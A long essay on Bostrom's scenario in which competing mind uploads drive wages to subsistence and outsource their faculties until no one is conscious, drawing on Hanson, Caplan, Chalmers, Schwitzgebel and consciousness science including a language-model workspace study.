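Resources cannot grow as fast as the number of uploads. Even if a civilisation expanded in every direction at the speed of light, the volume it had reached would grow only as the cube of the time. Between day 133 and day 266, that volume would increase eightfold, while the number of uploads would increase by a factor of about 10^40. By day 266, the civilisation would have expanded less than three quarters of a light year, and the nearest star beyond the Sun is more than four light years away.

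Slower copying would only delay the fall to subsistence incomes. A population that doubled once a century would still reach 10^80 in about 26,600 years, less time than light takes to cross the Milky Way. In 1998, Damien Broderick suggested on the Extropians' mailing list that a lot would depend on whether an upload needed a supercomputer or a machine the size of a grain of sand. Hanson replied that such details affect the size of the hardware and of the initial population, but that the prediction of subsistence wages "remains unchanged".

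This arithmetic proves that population growth must stop, but not that poverty will stop it. Uploads might stop copying themselves because few of them wanted more copies, or because a law forbade it. Bostrom claims that without social limits on reproduction, scarcity will drive average income down until frequent copying is impossible. A welfare programme could not prevent this, because if it guaranteed every upload an income and let uploads copy themselves freely, it would soon go bankrupt, however fast the economy grew.

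### Poor workers and rich owners

Hanson's forecast is much the same as Bostrom's, but he doesn't regard it as a disaster. He expects uploads to give up "frills", by which he means consumption that doesn't pay for itself in long-term productivity, but he also expects total wealth to rise. He says a person who owned a varied portfolio, including shares in firms that lend to uploads, would lose her wage but gain more than that from her investments, so she could stop working and still keep getting richer.

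He would rather tax copies than ban them, and give the money to those who lose out. He admits in a footnote that, counted per copy, this would tax the poor to benefit the relatively rich. He also admits that governments have often failed to make such bargains even when everyone could have gained.

Hanson compares an upload who makes poor copies to a parent. Parents have children even though they could be richer without them, and an upload may likewise prefer many poorer copies to a single rich one. But lenders would pick uploads who agree to be copied, and selection would multiply those who agree most readily. Their consent would therefore reflect the kind of people who were selected, which makes it weaker evidence that their lives are good. Still, we usually let people judge for themselves whether their lives are worth living, and anyone who wants to overrule the uploads needs a reason that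 would not also imply that most people in history had lives not worth living.

Hanson expanded the essay into a book, *The Age of Em* (2016), in which he calls uploads "ems". He estimates that once engineers have scanned 1,000 humans who compete for jobs and found 1,000 useful ways to tweak their minds, almost all wages will fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. In his scenario, most wages go to copies of the 1,000 most productive humans. Ems work perhaps 12 hours of each subjective day, and most are temporary copies made for one short task. But they need not suffer hunger, sickness or dirt, and they spend their leisure in very comfortable and beautiful virtual surroundings. In MIT IDE's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, he says more starkly that wages "barely cover the cost for an em to exist".

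A factor of four allows very different lives. Bayesian Investor's review *The Age of Em* (2016) asks whether wages would be 50 per cent above subsistence or 1 per cent. An em could spend a third of its income on something other than staying in existence if wages were 50 per cent above subsistence, but almost nothing if they were 1 per cent above. The reviewer also thought that by some reasonable measures ems would be rich compared with people today.

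In the book's version of the evolutionary disequilibrium, Hanson calls the present the "Dreamtime", a period when wealth has relaxed the old cultural pressures and let people behave in ways that do not help them reproduce. He expects later individuals to be poor again and to behave adaptively. But the ems remain recognisably human, because he assumes brains will still be too poorly understood for anyone to make more than a few tweaks. Bostrom does not make this assumption when he imagines minds that replace their own parts.

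### Caplan's objections

Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's at George Mason, disliked much of the book but accepted the Malthusian part. In an Econlib post on the book's release day, he called Malthus's model a colossal failure for biological humans but said it "finally comes into its own" once people can copy minds like software. He then published ten objections, several about what sort of minds would fill the jobs and how their owners would treat them.

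Hanson describes ems who fall in love, practise religions and form friendships, since they are copies of people who do these things. Caplan replies that employers will choose whom to copy, and asks why they would not choose "humble workaholics with minimal personal life". In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson grants that ems may be somewhat more submissive and hard-working than we are. He points out that men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week on average between about 1820 and 1850, and that we still understand them by analogy with ourselves. He also thinks the best evidence of what ems would be like comes from the few hundred most productive people alive today, who are nothing like robots.

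Caplan (2016) also expects most ems to be slaves, because most humans would feel little sympathy for them and the law would follow those feelings. In another post (2016) he compares the likely treatment of ems to how we treat video game characters. Humans would at first decide which brains to copy, and could select docile ones. A self-interested owner would have only one reason for restraint. He does not know how much each worker can do, so harsh targets lead him to punish people who are already doing their best. With ems, he could find out by running a few dozen copies under threat of death, then demand as much from all the others as those copies achieved. Caplan (2016) cites Stalin's nuclear scientists to show that terror can motivate complex work when the workers are not free to leave.

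In *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson draws on the history of forced labour to question whether ems would be enslaved. Threats of pain suited work such as rowing a galley or picking cotton, but owners who needed judgement or initiative usually gave slaves more discretion and let them keep some of their earnings. He thinks ems would mostly do complex work, where a debt contract would serve an investor as well as ownership. Owning a worker would also bring little profit if her wages were only slightly more than her upkeep. And because the first scans would destroy the brains of those successfully scanned, people would be unlikely to volunteer if they expected slavery. But Hanson concedes that if the law allowed slavery, copies of a single enslaved em could fill a whole sector of the economy.

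Hanson put slaves at about 10 per cent of the population in both the Roman Empire and the American South, but the 1860 census counted roughly a third of the people in the slave states as enslaved. Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, put this passage first in a list of statements in the review that he called simply wrong. Caplan's assumption about monitoring also has a weakness. Peter McCluskey, a reader of Caplan's blog, observed that if a human owner checked on ordinary ems once a day, the ems would live through three or four years between inspections.

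Caplan checked claims on five random pages of the book and judged 80 per cent of them wrong. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson recounted and got 63 per cent, half of which came from Caplan's belief that ems would be literally robot-like. Hanson says they agree that a competitive em world will seek the most productive combination of people, mental tweaks, training and working habits, which matters more for Bostrom's argument than the error count. On this view, friendship and humane treatment will last if they make workers more productive. Hanson is confident that they do, but Caplan is not. In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson says that Caplan, like the blogger Scott Alexander, thinks competition tends towards hell unless moral feeling or luck holds it back.

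The hell Caplan predicts doesn't distress him, because he doubts that ems would be conscious. Unconscious ems would suffer no more than paper in a shredder, and biological humans would be enormously rich. He sees no more reason to pity humans for losing their jobs than to pity General Motors shareholders for not assembling cars. But he doesn't think Hanson is justified in expecting humans to stay rich. If each generation of ems had a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human property, and about a hundred generations passed in a human year, the chance of a seizure that year would be around 40 per cent. Hanson answers that he had offered "a reasonable hope" and could promise little beyond the first year or two.

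Hanson and Caplan also disagree about how fast the economy would grow. In Hanson's book, it doubles every month. Caplan would be amazed if ems even doubled the present growth rate. He thinks zoning rules alone might prevent that, and that faster change always runs into further obstacles. Hanson replies that people could have said the same before farming or industry, and that any city or nation that removed the obstacles might quickly dominate the world. Caplan may well be right about monthly doubling, but slower growth would not keep wages up, because wages fall to subsistence sooner if the economy grows slowly while minds multiply quickly.

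### The premises behind subsistence wages

Bill Woolsey, another of Caplan's readers, asked why anyone would want so many ems. In Malthus's day, sexual desire led to children whether or not their parents had planned them, but no similar desire leads to copies. Hanson had already given an answer in his 1994 essay, where the lender has a motive for making copies even if the lawyer does not. As long as a copy can earn more than it costs to run, someone can profit by making it, and that profit disappears only when wages have fallen to the running cost.

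For copying to push incomes down to subsistence, it only has to be fast enough for the number of workers to catch up with demand, and cheap enough for a worker to repay the cost out of her wages. Expensive hardware would raise the subsistence wage, but the worker would be no better off because the extra money would go to the hardware's owner.

How far wages fall depends partly on whether copies inherit the original's willingness to work for little. If they did not, selection could not spread that willingness, and wages would tend to stop falling at the lowest level ordinary people would accept. It's hard to see how exact copies could fail to inherit it, at least at first. An upload's values might drift as it aged, but lenders could return to an earlier saved version.

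Even if all this holds, it determines only income from labour. Some uploads could live on investments and decline to be copied, and Hanson thinks they might live almost for ever, though as a shrinking share of the population. Average income could therefore fall close to subsistence, as Bostrom claims, while a minority of owners lived comfortably. It is uncertain whether they could keep their property, and Caplan's 40 per cent shows how much depends on this.

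Unlimited copying is the premise people could most easily change. In his book, Hanson assumes that ems have not organised to avoid competing with one another, and in the 1994 essay he allows that a family of copies might limit its numbers to keep its wages up. That works only until a rival family offers the same skills for less. A government could restrict copying by law, but if other countries allowed it, the work and the uploads could move there. Hanson accepts that strong global coordination could keep wages up, but doubts that anyone could carry out the surveillance it would require.

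## How outsourcing mental functions could leave no one conscious

In the first of his two scenarios, "The Mindless Outsourcers", Bostrom, unlike Hanson, supposes that engineers learn to separate the working parts of uploaded minds. Uploads who want to stay competitive then replace more and more of themselves with parts they buy or rent.

### One upload's purchases

Suppose Ruth, an insurance assessor, is an upload. She reads claims, works out what they are worth, writes reports and chooses her clients. Wages are barely above the cost of hardware, so even a small saving matters to her.

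At first, advances in neuroscience and artificial intelligence let engineers isolate single modules of an uploaded mind, such as the one that does arithmetic, and connect them to modules from other uploads. Ruth loses nothing at this stage, because she keeps her gift for mental arithmetic even if a company has copied it.

Bostrom suggests that modules from different people might need training before they can communicate, and that modules built to a common standard would be more productive because they could cooperate with more partners. There might be several standards, with some modules specialising in translating between them. To use these modules, Ruth has to retrain parts of her mind to send and receive signals in a standard form. She keeps all her faculties, but some now work more like everybody else's.

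Ruth then asks why she needs to know arithmetic when she can buy time on a module that does it better. A person with a calculator still has to feed the neurons she once used for long division, but Ruth can delete hers and stop paying to run them. If those neurons took up a tenth of her hardware and she used them for fifteen minutes a day, she could share one module with 95 other uploads and save almost a tenth of her costs. She has lost a skill, and perhaps some pleasure in using it, but hardly anyone would say she no longer exists.

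Next, Ruth hires a language module to put her thoughts into words. This is a bigger change, since she used to do much of her thinking by talking to herself. But people who lose most of their language after a stroke are still conscious, and Ruth still has thoughts for the module to express. She also still perceives, remembers, wants things and makes her own decisions.

Ruth gives up the last of these when she buys an executive module, which scans her goals and manages her assets to fulfil them. She no longer decides anything, and what remains is a record of what she wants, legal title to some property, and whatever parts of her mind she has not yet replaced, which might include her capacity to enjoy the results. If that capacity costs anything to run and earns nothing, an upload without it can undercut her.

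Bostrom does not say at which purchase consciousness disappears. Ruth's friends might not notice when it did, because her language module would still answer when they asked how she was. The philosopher David Chalmers has argued that consciousness would not fade if somebody replaced a brain's neurons one at a time with chips that did exactly the same job, since otherwise the person would be badly wrong about her own experience while reasoning perfectly well. But his argument applies only if the replacements preserve the brain's organisation in fine detail, and Ruth is swapping whole faculties for ones that may be organised quite differently.

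Some uploads would rather do things for themselves. Bostrom compares them to hobbyists who grow their own vegetables or knit their own cardigans. People can afford such hobbies today because they earn much more than they need to survive, but an upload who does her own arithmetic has to charge more than Ruth does for the same work. So even if Ruth refused to outsource anything beyond language, it would make little difference in the long run, as long as someone else outsourced more and made copies of themselves.

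*Technology will destroy human nature*, an essay on Kaj Sotala's website, treats our current inability to outsource mental functions as one of several constraints that keep minds human. Without that constraint, people would cut away parts of their brains "until there is no conscious experience left". The essay assumes that the programs replacing those parts are unconscious. Bostrom's modules, by contrast, come from uploaded people, so he needs some reason to think that neither the modules nor the systems they form are conscious.

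### When it pays to buy part of a mind

Outsourcing could leave a society with no conscious members only if three conditions hold. First, modules must work outside the minds they came from. Second, some other arrangement must be more efficient than bundles of modules about the size of a human mind, or people like Ruth before her purchases would survive the competition. Third, neither single modules nor large assemblies of them can be conscious, because any that were would count as members of the society, however strange.

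Psychologists and philosophers have long disagreed about how far the mind can be divided into separate modules. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), Jerry Fodor argued that the systems for seeing and for understanding speech are largely self-contained, but that reasoning and planning are not, because almost anything a person believes may be relevant to a decision. If he was right, Ruth could probably buy modules for arithmetic and perhaps parts of language, but an executive module would need access to nearly everything she knows.

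Bostrom concedes that a mathematics module might have to be tailored to the language module, and both to the executive module, before the three could work together effectively. Standardisation might then be "almost completely unworkable", and the most efficient unit might be a bundle of abilities much like a human mind. But he sees no compelling reason to be confident of this. Software is free of the limits on brains, which had to fit inside skulls and grow during childhood, and could not exchange parts.

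*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* cites work by Sotala and Valpola (2012) on "mind coalescence", in which previously separate uploads merge. If whole minds could merge, parts of different minds could presumably learn to work together too. But nobody has yet merged two human minds, so both ideas are speculative.

Economists have a theory about a similar choice, which Bostrom mentions only in an endnote. In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), Ronald Coase asked why firms exist if markets coordinate work well. A manufacturer could, for example, hire a different typist for every letter. Coase answered that using a market has costs. The manufacturer would have to find out who was available and at what price, then negotiate a contract for each letter. Employing a typist and telling her what to do is often cheaper. A firm therefore grows until organising one more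 task inside it would cost as much as buying that task outside.

Ruth would use the same comparison to decide what to buy. She could easily buy arithmetic, because a sum is easy to state and its answer is easy to check. But she relies on twenty years of memories to sense which claimants are lying, and explaining those to an outside module might take longer than judging the claim herself. An executive module could also cheat her, since it would know her goals and control her money. Presumably this is why Bostrom describes such modules as "certified".

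Better technology could favour either smaller or larger units. Fast communication makes it cheaper to buy from outside, but copying and editing minds could make it cheaper to run a large organisation, because its parts could share memories and goals. The most efficient bundle of mental functions could be much smaller or much larger than a human mind, and it would be a coincidence if it were exactly the same size. This supports Bostrom's argument less than it seems to, because a system need not be the size of a human mind to be conscious. One with twice Ruth's faculties might have a richer inner life than she does.

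Firms also differ from minds in that their boundaries depend on who owns what. A firm that sells its computers and rents them back no longer owns them, but its staff go on using them as before. If Ruth sold her visual system and rented it back, and it stayed connected to the rest of her, she would presumably see exactly as before. Consciousness is more likely to depend on how the parts of a mind interact than on who owns them, so outsourcing threatens it only when it reduces that interaction.

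By Coase's reasoning, Ruth is most likely to outsource tasks that need only a short instruction and a short reply. The faculties most closely connected to the rest of her mind are the most expensive to buy separately. If consciousness depends on those faculties, uploads might outsource a great deal and still keep a conscious core. But this applies only to minds that start out human and change one purchase at a time. Somebody could also assemble a competitor from modules without a conscious core.

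### Could a colony of modules be conscious?

If human-sized minds disappeared, their successors might be single modules, vast colonies of modules, or minds about as complex as ours but radically different in design. Bostrom thinks most of us would value the last kind only if we believed it could have conscious experience. He argues that we don't usually value simpler entities for their own sake. His examples are that nobody thinks it wrong to erase a piece of computer code, and that we don't think a surgeon harms anyone by removing a module that causes epilepsy if the rest of the brain then works better.

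The surgical example proves little about outsourcing. The surgeon harms nobody because the patient is still there afterwards and is better off, whereas outsourcing may leave no one conscious. The example also doesn't rule out that a large part of a brain could be conscious by itself. Surgeons have removed or disconnected an entire hemisphere in children with severe epilepsy, and the children have remained conscious with the other one. An arithmetic module may well feel nothing, but we can be less sure that this is true of a module that contains half a mind.

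Bostrom's argument about the colonies relies on comparing them with corporations and nation states. The comparison shows that organisation and intelligence are not enough to make us care about something, but not that we are right to assume corporations and states have no experiences beyond those of their members.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel challenged this assumption in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (2015). Materialists hold that a being is conscious because of how its matter is organised. Schwitzgebel imagines aliens whose brains are spread across detachable limbs that communicate by light, and others whose heads contain millions of insects instead of neurons. If they behaved as intelligently as we do, he thinks, it would be prejudice to deny that they were conscious. By the same reasoning, we can't deny that the United States is conscious merely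 because its parts are separated in space or are themselves living things. Its people exchange vast amounts of information, and together they monitor its surroundings, defend it and describe it to others. Schwitzgebel allows that a reader might sooner give up materialism than accept that the United States is probably conscious.

One way to deny that the United States is conscious is to hold that a conscious being cannot be made of other conscious beings. Hilary Putnam proposed in the 1960s that nothing capable of feeling pain can consist of parts that are each capable of feeling pain, partly so that a swarm of bees would not count as a single sufferer. Such a rule would exclude the United States because Americans are conscious, but it would not exclude a colony of modules that individually felt nothing. Bostrom's argument depends on such colonies being unconscious.

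Colonies would also resemble brains more closely than corporations do. Employees mostly communicate by talking and writing, which is extremely slow compared with the traffic along the roughly 200 million nerve fibres that join the two halves of a human brain. Bostrom expects modules to exchange high-bandwidth signals, so his analogy with corporations is weak.

Much would depend on the kind of work the colonies did. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) discusses minds composed of many smaller intellects, and *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of its third chapter, notes that such minds are especially good at tasks that can be split up and done in parallel. The parts need to communicate very little during such work, so a colony that specialised in it would be more like a corporation. Schwitzgebel's argument gives a materialist reason to doubt that a society of modules would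 contain no one conscious, but it doesn't establish which colonies would be conscious or whether they would enjoy their lives.

### A Disneyland without children

Bostrom returned to the scenario in chapter 11 of *Superintelligence*, which concerns "multipolar" futures, where many powers compete after the arrival of machine intelligence. According to *Superintelligence 18*, the same group's summary of the middle of the chapter, he first discusses emulated workers who might live much like slaves and be selected for liking it, and copies that employers make for a short job and then switch off. He later suggests that, in the long run, artificial minds might not be conscious if consciousness was not the most effective way for them to earn wages. They would also become less distinct from one another as they outsourced more of their thinking. If Ruth and her rivals all rent the same modules, they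 may eventually differ in little more than their goals and bank balances.

In a passage that Scott Alexander quotes in *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014), Bostrom repeats the description of the uninhabited society almost word for word but gives it a new ending. He writes of "economic miracles and technological awesomeness, with nobody there to benefit", and compares this society to a Disneyland without children.

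The reading group's summary also includes Hanson's plea that people not disown their descendants too hastily. He advises them to look at a future era from the point of view of its typical residents and find out what they enjoy and what makes them proud. This is sensible advice about ems, but nobody could follow it in Bostrom's Disneyland, because no one there has a point of view. It might even mislead a visitor, since a good language module could produce a moving account of pride without feeling any.

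Alexander is less inclined than Hanson to look for the good side. He is "pretty sure" that harsh competition among minds that can edit themselves and each other removes everything that isn't economically productive, including love and art, and he thinks such a world is probably doomed. But he finds "a very faint glimmer of hope" in what might happen afterwards.

Alexander pictures an economy of tiny, extremely fast agents that act almost entirely by reflex. Each always does whatever pays best, so an outsider could predict how a cubic metre of them would behave without modelling any single agent, and might mistake their regularities for laws of physics. He suggests that this new physics might eventually give rise to life, as ordinary physics did. Economic activity could form patterns, somewhat like today's business cycles, and some of these might begin to copy themselves. They could then evolve,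 perhaps into intelligent beings whose lives were much like ours. The underlying agents would keep making money and need not know that they were part of anything larger.

The suggestion is ingenious because none of the agents has to sacrifice anything. The patterns consist of what the agents were already doing for profit, so selection among the agents would not remove the patterns, at least at first. Alexander also considers whether the economy as a whole might become a mind, as an ant colony can seem more like an organism than an ant does. He expects that a central planner the agents designed in detail would be as unconscious as they are, but that one that emerged from a series of imperfect bargains might have "some wiggle room".

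For any of this to happen, economic patterns would have to copy themselves with variations that their copies inherit, and the economy would have to stay stable long enough for them to evolve. Alexander points out that self-copying patterns are possible in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. But people designed the well-known examples, and an economy might be able to support such patterns without ever producing one. Any patterns that did evolve would probably start changing how the agents behaved, because that would help the patterns spread. Some agents would then lose money, and agents that resisted the patterns would have an advantage.

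Even a successful pattern would be conscious only if a group of unconscious agents can be conscious, as the argument about colonies also assumes. It would also need protection from the pressure that had removed consciousness from the agents. Alexander doesn't suggest any, and accepts that the new beings might end up in their own Malthusian trap. He described his post as having fallen into "total crackpottery" and said that everything after the halfway mark should have been a science fiction story.

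Each of the new beings would also consist of a great many agents, and a single thought might take many of their transactions. A civilisation of these beings would therefore probably contain far less conscious life than the same matter and energy could have supported directly. This could still be a whimper by Bostrom's definition, which includes cases where what we value survives to only a minuscule degree.

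## Whether consciousness costs anything that selection could save

A rival could undercut Ruth by deleting her capacity for experience only if running that capacity uses resources. Selection removes a trait when some members of the population lack it, their copies also lack it, and doing without it takes fewer resources than keeping it, including the resources used by any substitute that performs the same function.

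Members of SL4 had argued about the conditions for selection months before Bostrom announced his essay there. In January 2004 Yudkowsky held that scarce resources were not enough, and that frequent deaths were needed to free them up. Perry Metzger answered that many single-celled organisms have no fixed life span and still evolve. Metzger was right that selection does not require anyone to die of old age. If Ruth never copies herself, and her rivals use every new computer to run another copy of themselves, her share of the population keeps shrinking even if she lives forever.

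If engineers can edit uploads, some will lack traits that others have, and their copies will lack them too. Whether lacking consciousness gives an upload an advantage depends on how much hardware consciousness uses and how much an unconscious replacement would need, and nobody knows either figure. Suppose the processes that make Ruth, an upload, conscious take up 5 per cent of her hardware. If they do nothing useful, a rival who deletes them saves 5 per cent. If they do something useful, and an unconscious module can do it with 3 per cent, the rival saves only 2 per cent, which may still decide who gets the work when wages are close to subsistence. If the module needs 8 per cent, the rival uses more hardware than Ruth, and she keeps her job. If consciousness is not a separate process, there may be nothing to delete.

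### The whistle and the steam

The idea that consciousness has no effect on behaviour, which Wright called the mainstream scientific view, is old. In 1874, T. H. Huxley compared consciousness to a locomotive's steam whistle, which accompanies the engine's work without influencing its machinery. Thomas Clark argues in *Experience and Autonomy* that brain processes alone appear sufficient to control behaviour. In *a new hypothesis about consciousness* (2018), the biologist Jerry Coyne reports a proposal by the psychologists David Oakley and Peter Halligan that natural selection shaped how brains take in information and act on it, but consciousness itself "does not confer any particular advantage".

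The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad applies such a view to evolution in *Mind-Blindness, the Blind Watchmaker, and Mind over Matter*. He writes that natural selection can no more distinguish between two systems that behave identically than we can. But selection among uploads would also act on running costs, and two programs that always give the same answers can need very different amounts of hardware.

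Huxley's comparison could mean that experience uses energy, as a real whistle uses steam, or that it merely accompanies certain processes and needs no energy of its own. On the second view, removing experience while keeping those processes would save nothing. Consciousness would last as long as the most productive uploads happened to use the right processes, and would disappear if engineers replaced those processes for some unrelated reason. It would start out common among uploads, because the first ones would all be copies of human brains. Random copying errors would not gradually remove it, since Bostrom points out that an upload could check each copy against the original before running it.

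If experience uses resources and contributes nothing, competition would remove it as soon as somebody could separate it from the useful machinery. Natural selection may have had no way to separate them, but an engineer might. However, nobody has yet found that experience uses resources of its own. Deep anaesthesia can cut the brain's energy use by about half, but an anaesthetised patient has also stopped planning, talking and moving, so the reduction doesn't measure the energy used by experience alone.

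William James raised a problem for the view that feelings have no effects. Burns hurt, and food is pleasant when we are hungry. If feelings made no difference to behaviour, a creature that found burns delightful would survive just as well, so long as it still pulled its hand away. Selection therefore could not have matched pleasant feelings to things that help us. One can reply that the laws connecting brain states with feelings happen to produce this match, but then the match is an enormous coincidence. James's argument is a good reason to take more seriously the views on which consciousness helps produce behaviour.

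### Faithful copies and redesigned minds

Perhaps consciousness is a set of functions. Meese, in *The How and Why of Consciousness?*, describes a "hard-core physicalism" on which nothing about subjective experience needs explaining beyond the functions that underlie it. On this view, pain might be whatever state results from injury and makes a creature pull away, protect the wound and avoid the cause in future. Competition would then remove pain if and only if it removed those functions.

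David Chalmers rejects this physicalism, because he thinks that a description of functions leaves out what experience is like. He nevertheless argues that functions determine which experiences a system has. The previous section mentioned his case of a brain whose neurons give way, one at a time, to chips. He set it out fully in a 1995 paper, *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red.)

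Each chip receives and sends the same signals as the neuron it replaces, so the finished silicon brain has the same functional organisation as the original, meaning the same pattern of causes and effects among its parts. If the silicon brain feels nothing, experience either vanished all at once when a particular neuron was replaced, or it faded. A sudden loss is hard to believe, because it would make all experience depend on one cell out of billions. If experience faded, there was a stage at which somebody watching a basketball game saw only faint pinks where she used to see bright reds. She would still sincerely say that the colours were as vivid as ever, because the chips passed on the same signals to the parts of her brain that form judgements and control speech. Chalmers finds it implausible that a person whose reasoning is in perfect order could be so wrong about her own experience.

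Chalmers adds a second case to show that the silicon brain not only has experiences but has the same ones as the original. Suppose a silicon copy of your visual system would give you blue where you now have red, and surgeons install it beside the original with a switch between the two. As they flip the switch, your experience changes from red to blue and back, but you notice nothing because the two circuits affect the rest of your brain in exactly the same way. Chalmers thinks it much more reasonable to conclude that both circuits produce the same experience.

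This argument rests on plausibility. Some blind patients insist that they can see, so people can be badly wrong about their own experience. But these patients have brain damage that disturbs their judgement, and the person with the chips has no such damage. The step from chips to software is also open to doubt. In *You Can't Argue with a Zombie*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier describes leading a class at Dartmouth through a thought experiment that replaced silicon neurons with software ones. He hoped to shake the students' assumption that nothing fundamental would change. Chalmers accepts the step if the software preserves the pattern of causes and effects.

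If Chalmers is right, a faithful upload is conscious, and so is every faithful copy of it. The basketball game also shows why his argument does not cover redesigned minds, such as Ruth's after her purchases. The woman watching the game keeps making the same judgements because every part involved in making them receives the same signals as before. A redesign may replace those parts. If a new language module reports that the colours are vivid, it may have learned that people usually say so, and the report could then be false without any rational person being mistaken about her experience.

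A post to the Extropians' mailing list gives Deep Blue as an example of intelligence without consciousness, as far as we know. This IBM computer beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by examining about 200 million positions a second, a method nothing like Kasparov's. It also weighed more than a tonne and used thousands of watts, while a human brain uses about 20. If the two had competed on energy use, Kasparov would have won. Today a phone can beat any grandmaster using a few watts, so an unconscious substitute that at first uses far more energy than a conscious mind can end up using less.

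Limited resources rule out some substitutes for conscious minds, though. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up a stored reply to everything anyone might say, which is a clear case of clever behaviour with no mind behind it. But an alphabet of 30 characters allows about 10^147 messages of 100 characters, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so the machine couldn't store all its replies. An upload's competitors would need more compact designs that do some real processing, and we don't know how much of that processing would have to resemble ours.

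### Medina and Wilson on what experience is for

If consciousness is a useful way of doing something but other ways exist, competition will remove it unless it uses the fewest resources. Medina and Wilson disagreed about roughly this on SL4.

Medina, quoted in Wilson's reply, could think of only a few ways experience might seem to be a handicap, such as pain that disrupts thinking or an inexplicable desire to stare at shiny objects. He attributed these problems to the connection between the experience and the behaviour, which could presumably be changed without removing the experience. Wilson answered that such connections are a large part of what defines an experience. This is plausible, since a pain that never drew attention would hardly be a pain. A more efficient mind might therefore have to feel differently from us, but it does not follow that it would feel nothing.

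Wilson based his claim about efficiency partly on the idea that qualia are flaws caused by our poor knowledge of what goes on in our own heads. He thought complete self-knowledge would be tremendously powerful. But he also said that perfect reasoners would be more aware of their own minds than we are, so much of what he wanted to strip away seems to be the human way of picturing oneself. He wasn't sure what would count as removal. He could imagine a mind that used qualia only in a secondary, introspective process outside its main reasoning, but he didn't know whether it would still have subjective experience.

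He also conceded that experience is useful. Without qualia, he wrote, empathy stops functioning, and a mind would have to simulate other people instead, "given enough computing power". If so, predicting others who feel may take less computing power for a mind that also feels. That advantage would shrink as more of the others lost their feelings.

A blind person has lost the use of visual information as well as the experience of seeing, so Medina's comparison with blindness does not settle the matter. Blindsight is a closer test. People with damage to the primary visual cortex may say that they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet guess far better than chance where a light is or which way it is moving. In 2008 Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues described a man, known as TN, who had lost this area on both sides of the brain after two strokes. Although he was blind by every ordinary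 test, he walked down a cluttered corridor and avoided every obstacle.

Such abilities are a poor substitute for sight, because they are coarse and patients seldom use them unless asked to guess. In an essay quoted in the forum discussion *A potential solution to the hard problem*, the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey says that these patients "don't take ownership of their capacity to see". The philosopher Ian Phillips argued in 2021 that they may not even lack experience, and that blindsight is severely degraded conscious vision that patients are reluctant to call seeing. At most, then, blindsight is evidence that a brain can do some visual work without awareness. It gives no example of a person who does all of it that way, let alone with fewer resources.

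Practised skills are better evidence for substitutes that use fewer resources. Experts don't have to think about every movement, as beginners do. Sian Beilock and colleagues (2002) asked footballers to dribble a ball around cones while attending either to their feet or to a stream of spoken words. With their better foot, experienced players were faster when they attended to the words, while novices were faster when they attended to their feet. In an earlier study, Richard Haier and colleagues (1992) scanned people before and after several weeks of daily practice at the video game Tetris. The players' scores rose more than sevenfold, while much of their cortex used less energy. Neither experiment measured consciousness directly, since a player can be aware of a movement without attending to it. But both suggest that close attention takes a lot of resources and that the brain does without it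 once it has learned a routine.

Although there will always be something new to learn, an economy of uploads might need very little conscious learning, even if nothing unconscious could ever learn as well as a conscious mind. Each of us has to learn to dribble for ourselves, but uploads could share what one of them had learned. Suppose an upload spends 1,000 attentive hours on a skill, and a million other uploads then use a copy of the resulting routine for 10,000 hours each. The learning would make up one ten-millionth of the total work.

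### Workspaces in brains and language models

Whether an unconscious system could learn and plan as well as a conscious one depends on what consciousness contributes, and the leading theories give different answers. In a 2022 review, Anil Seth and Tim Bayne sorted these theories into four families. Higher-order theories hold that a mental state is conscious when the mind represents itself as being in that state. A second family emphasises signals that return from later to earlier stages of processing, and includes theories about how the brain predicts its input. The other two families are the most useful here because they give the clearest reasons for expecting efficient minds to be conscious or not.

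According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how strongly the parts of a physical system constrain one another as a whole, so two systems can behave identically though only one is conscious. Larissa Albantakis and colleagues (2014) looked at whether selection would favour integration. They evolved simple simulated creatures, with a handful of internal elements, that had to catch some falling blocks and avoid others. In harder versions of the task, the creatures evolved more integration. An unintegrated network could do the same job, but would need more elements. This gives some hope that efficiency and consciousness go together. But the theory also implies that an ordinary digital computer has hardly any consciousness, whatever program it runs, so most uploads would have almost none to begin with.

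Global workspace theory offers a stronger case that consciousness would survive competition. The brain runs many specialised processes in parallel and without awareness. On this theory, information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that makes it available to all of these processes at once, for speech, memory and planning. This arrangement might be efficient, because connecting each of a hundred processes directly to every other would take 4,950 links, while a central hub would need only a hundred. If a capable mind needs such a hub, competition would tend to preserve the hub.

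The evidence from brains does not yet favour either theory. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published recordings of brain activity from 256 people looking at images, to test predictions that supporters of both theories had agreed on beforehand. Integrated information theory predicted lasting synchrony at the back of the cortex, which the researchers did not find. Workspace theory predicted a burst of activity when an image disappeared, and that was largely missing too.

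Artificial networks offer another way to test whether a workspace is useful, since training rewards them only for performance. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues (2026) argue that one has formed in large language models. Their employer, the AI company Anthropic, trains such models to predict text and give useful answers, not to form a workspace. According to *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), a summary of the work, the team built a tool called the Jacobian lens, which measures how much an internal activation affects what a model eventually writes, averaged over many contexts, and so identifies the concepts that the model is "poised to verbalize".

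The team found this set of representations in a band of the model's intermediate layers and calls it the J-space. They liken it to the small part of our mental activity that we can put into words and reason with, as opposed to the automatic processing around it. If they are right, pressure for performance can produce a workspace without anyone trying to make anything conscious.

This finding may not apply to Bostrom's argument. Language models learn from text written by people, who have workspaces if the theory is true, so the models may have picked up a human way of organising thought that a system trained on something else would lack. The finding also doesn't show that a workspace is the most efficient arrangement, because nobody has made these models compete with equally capable ones that lack it.

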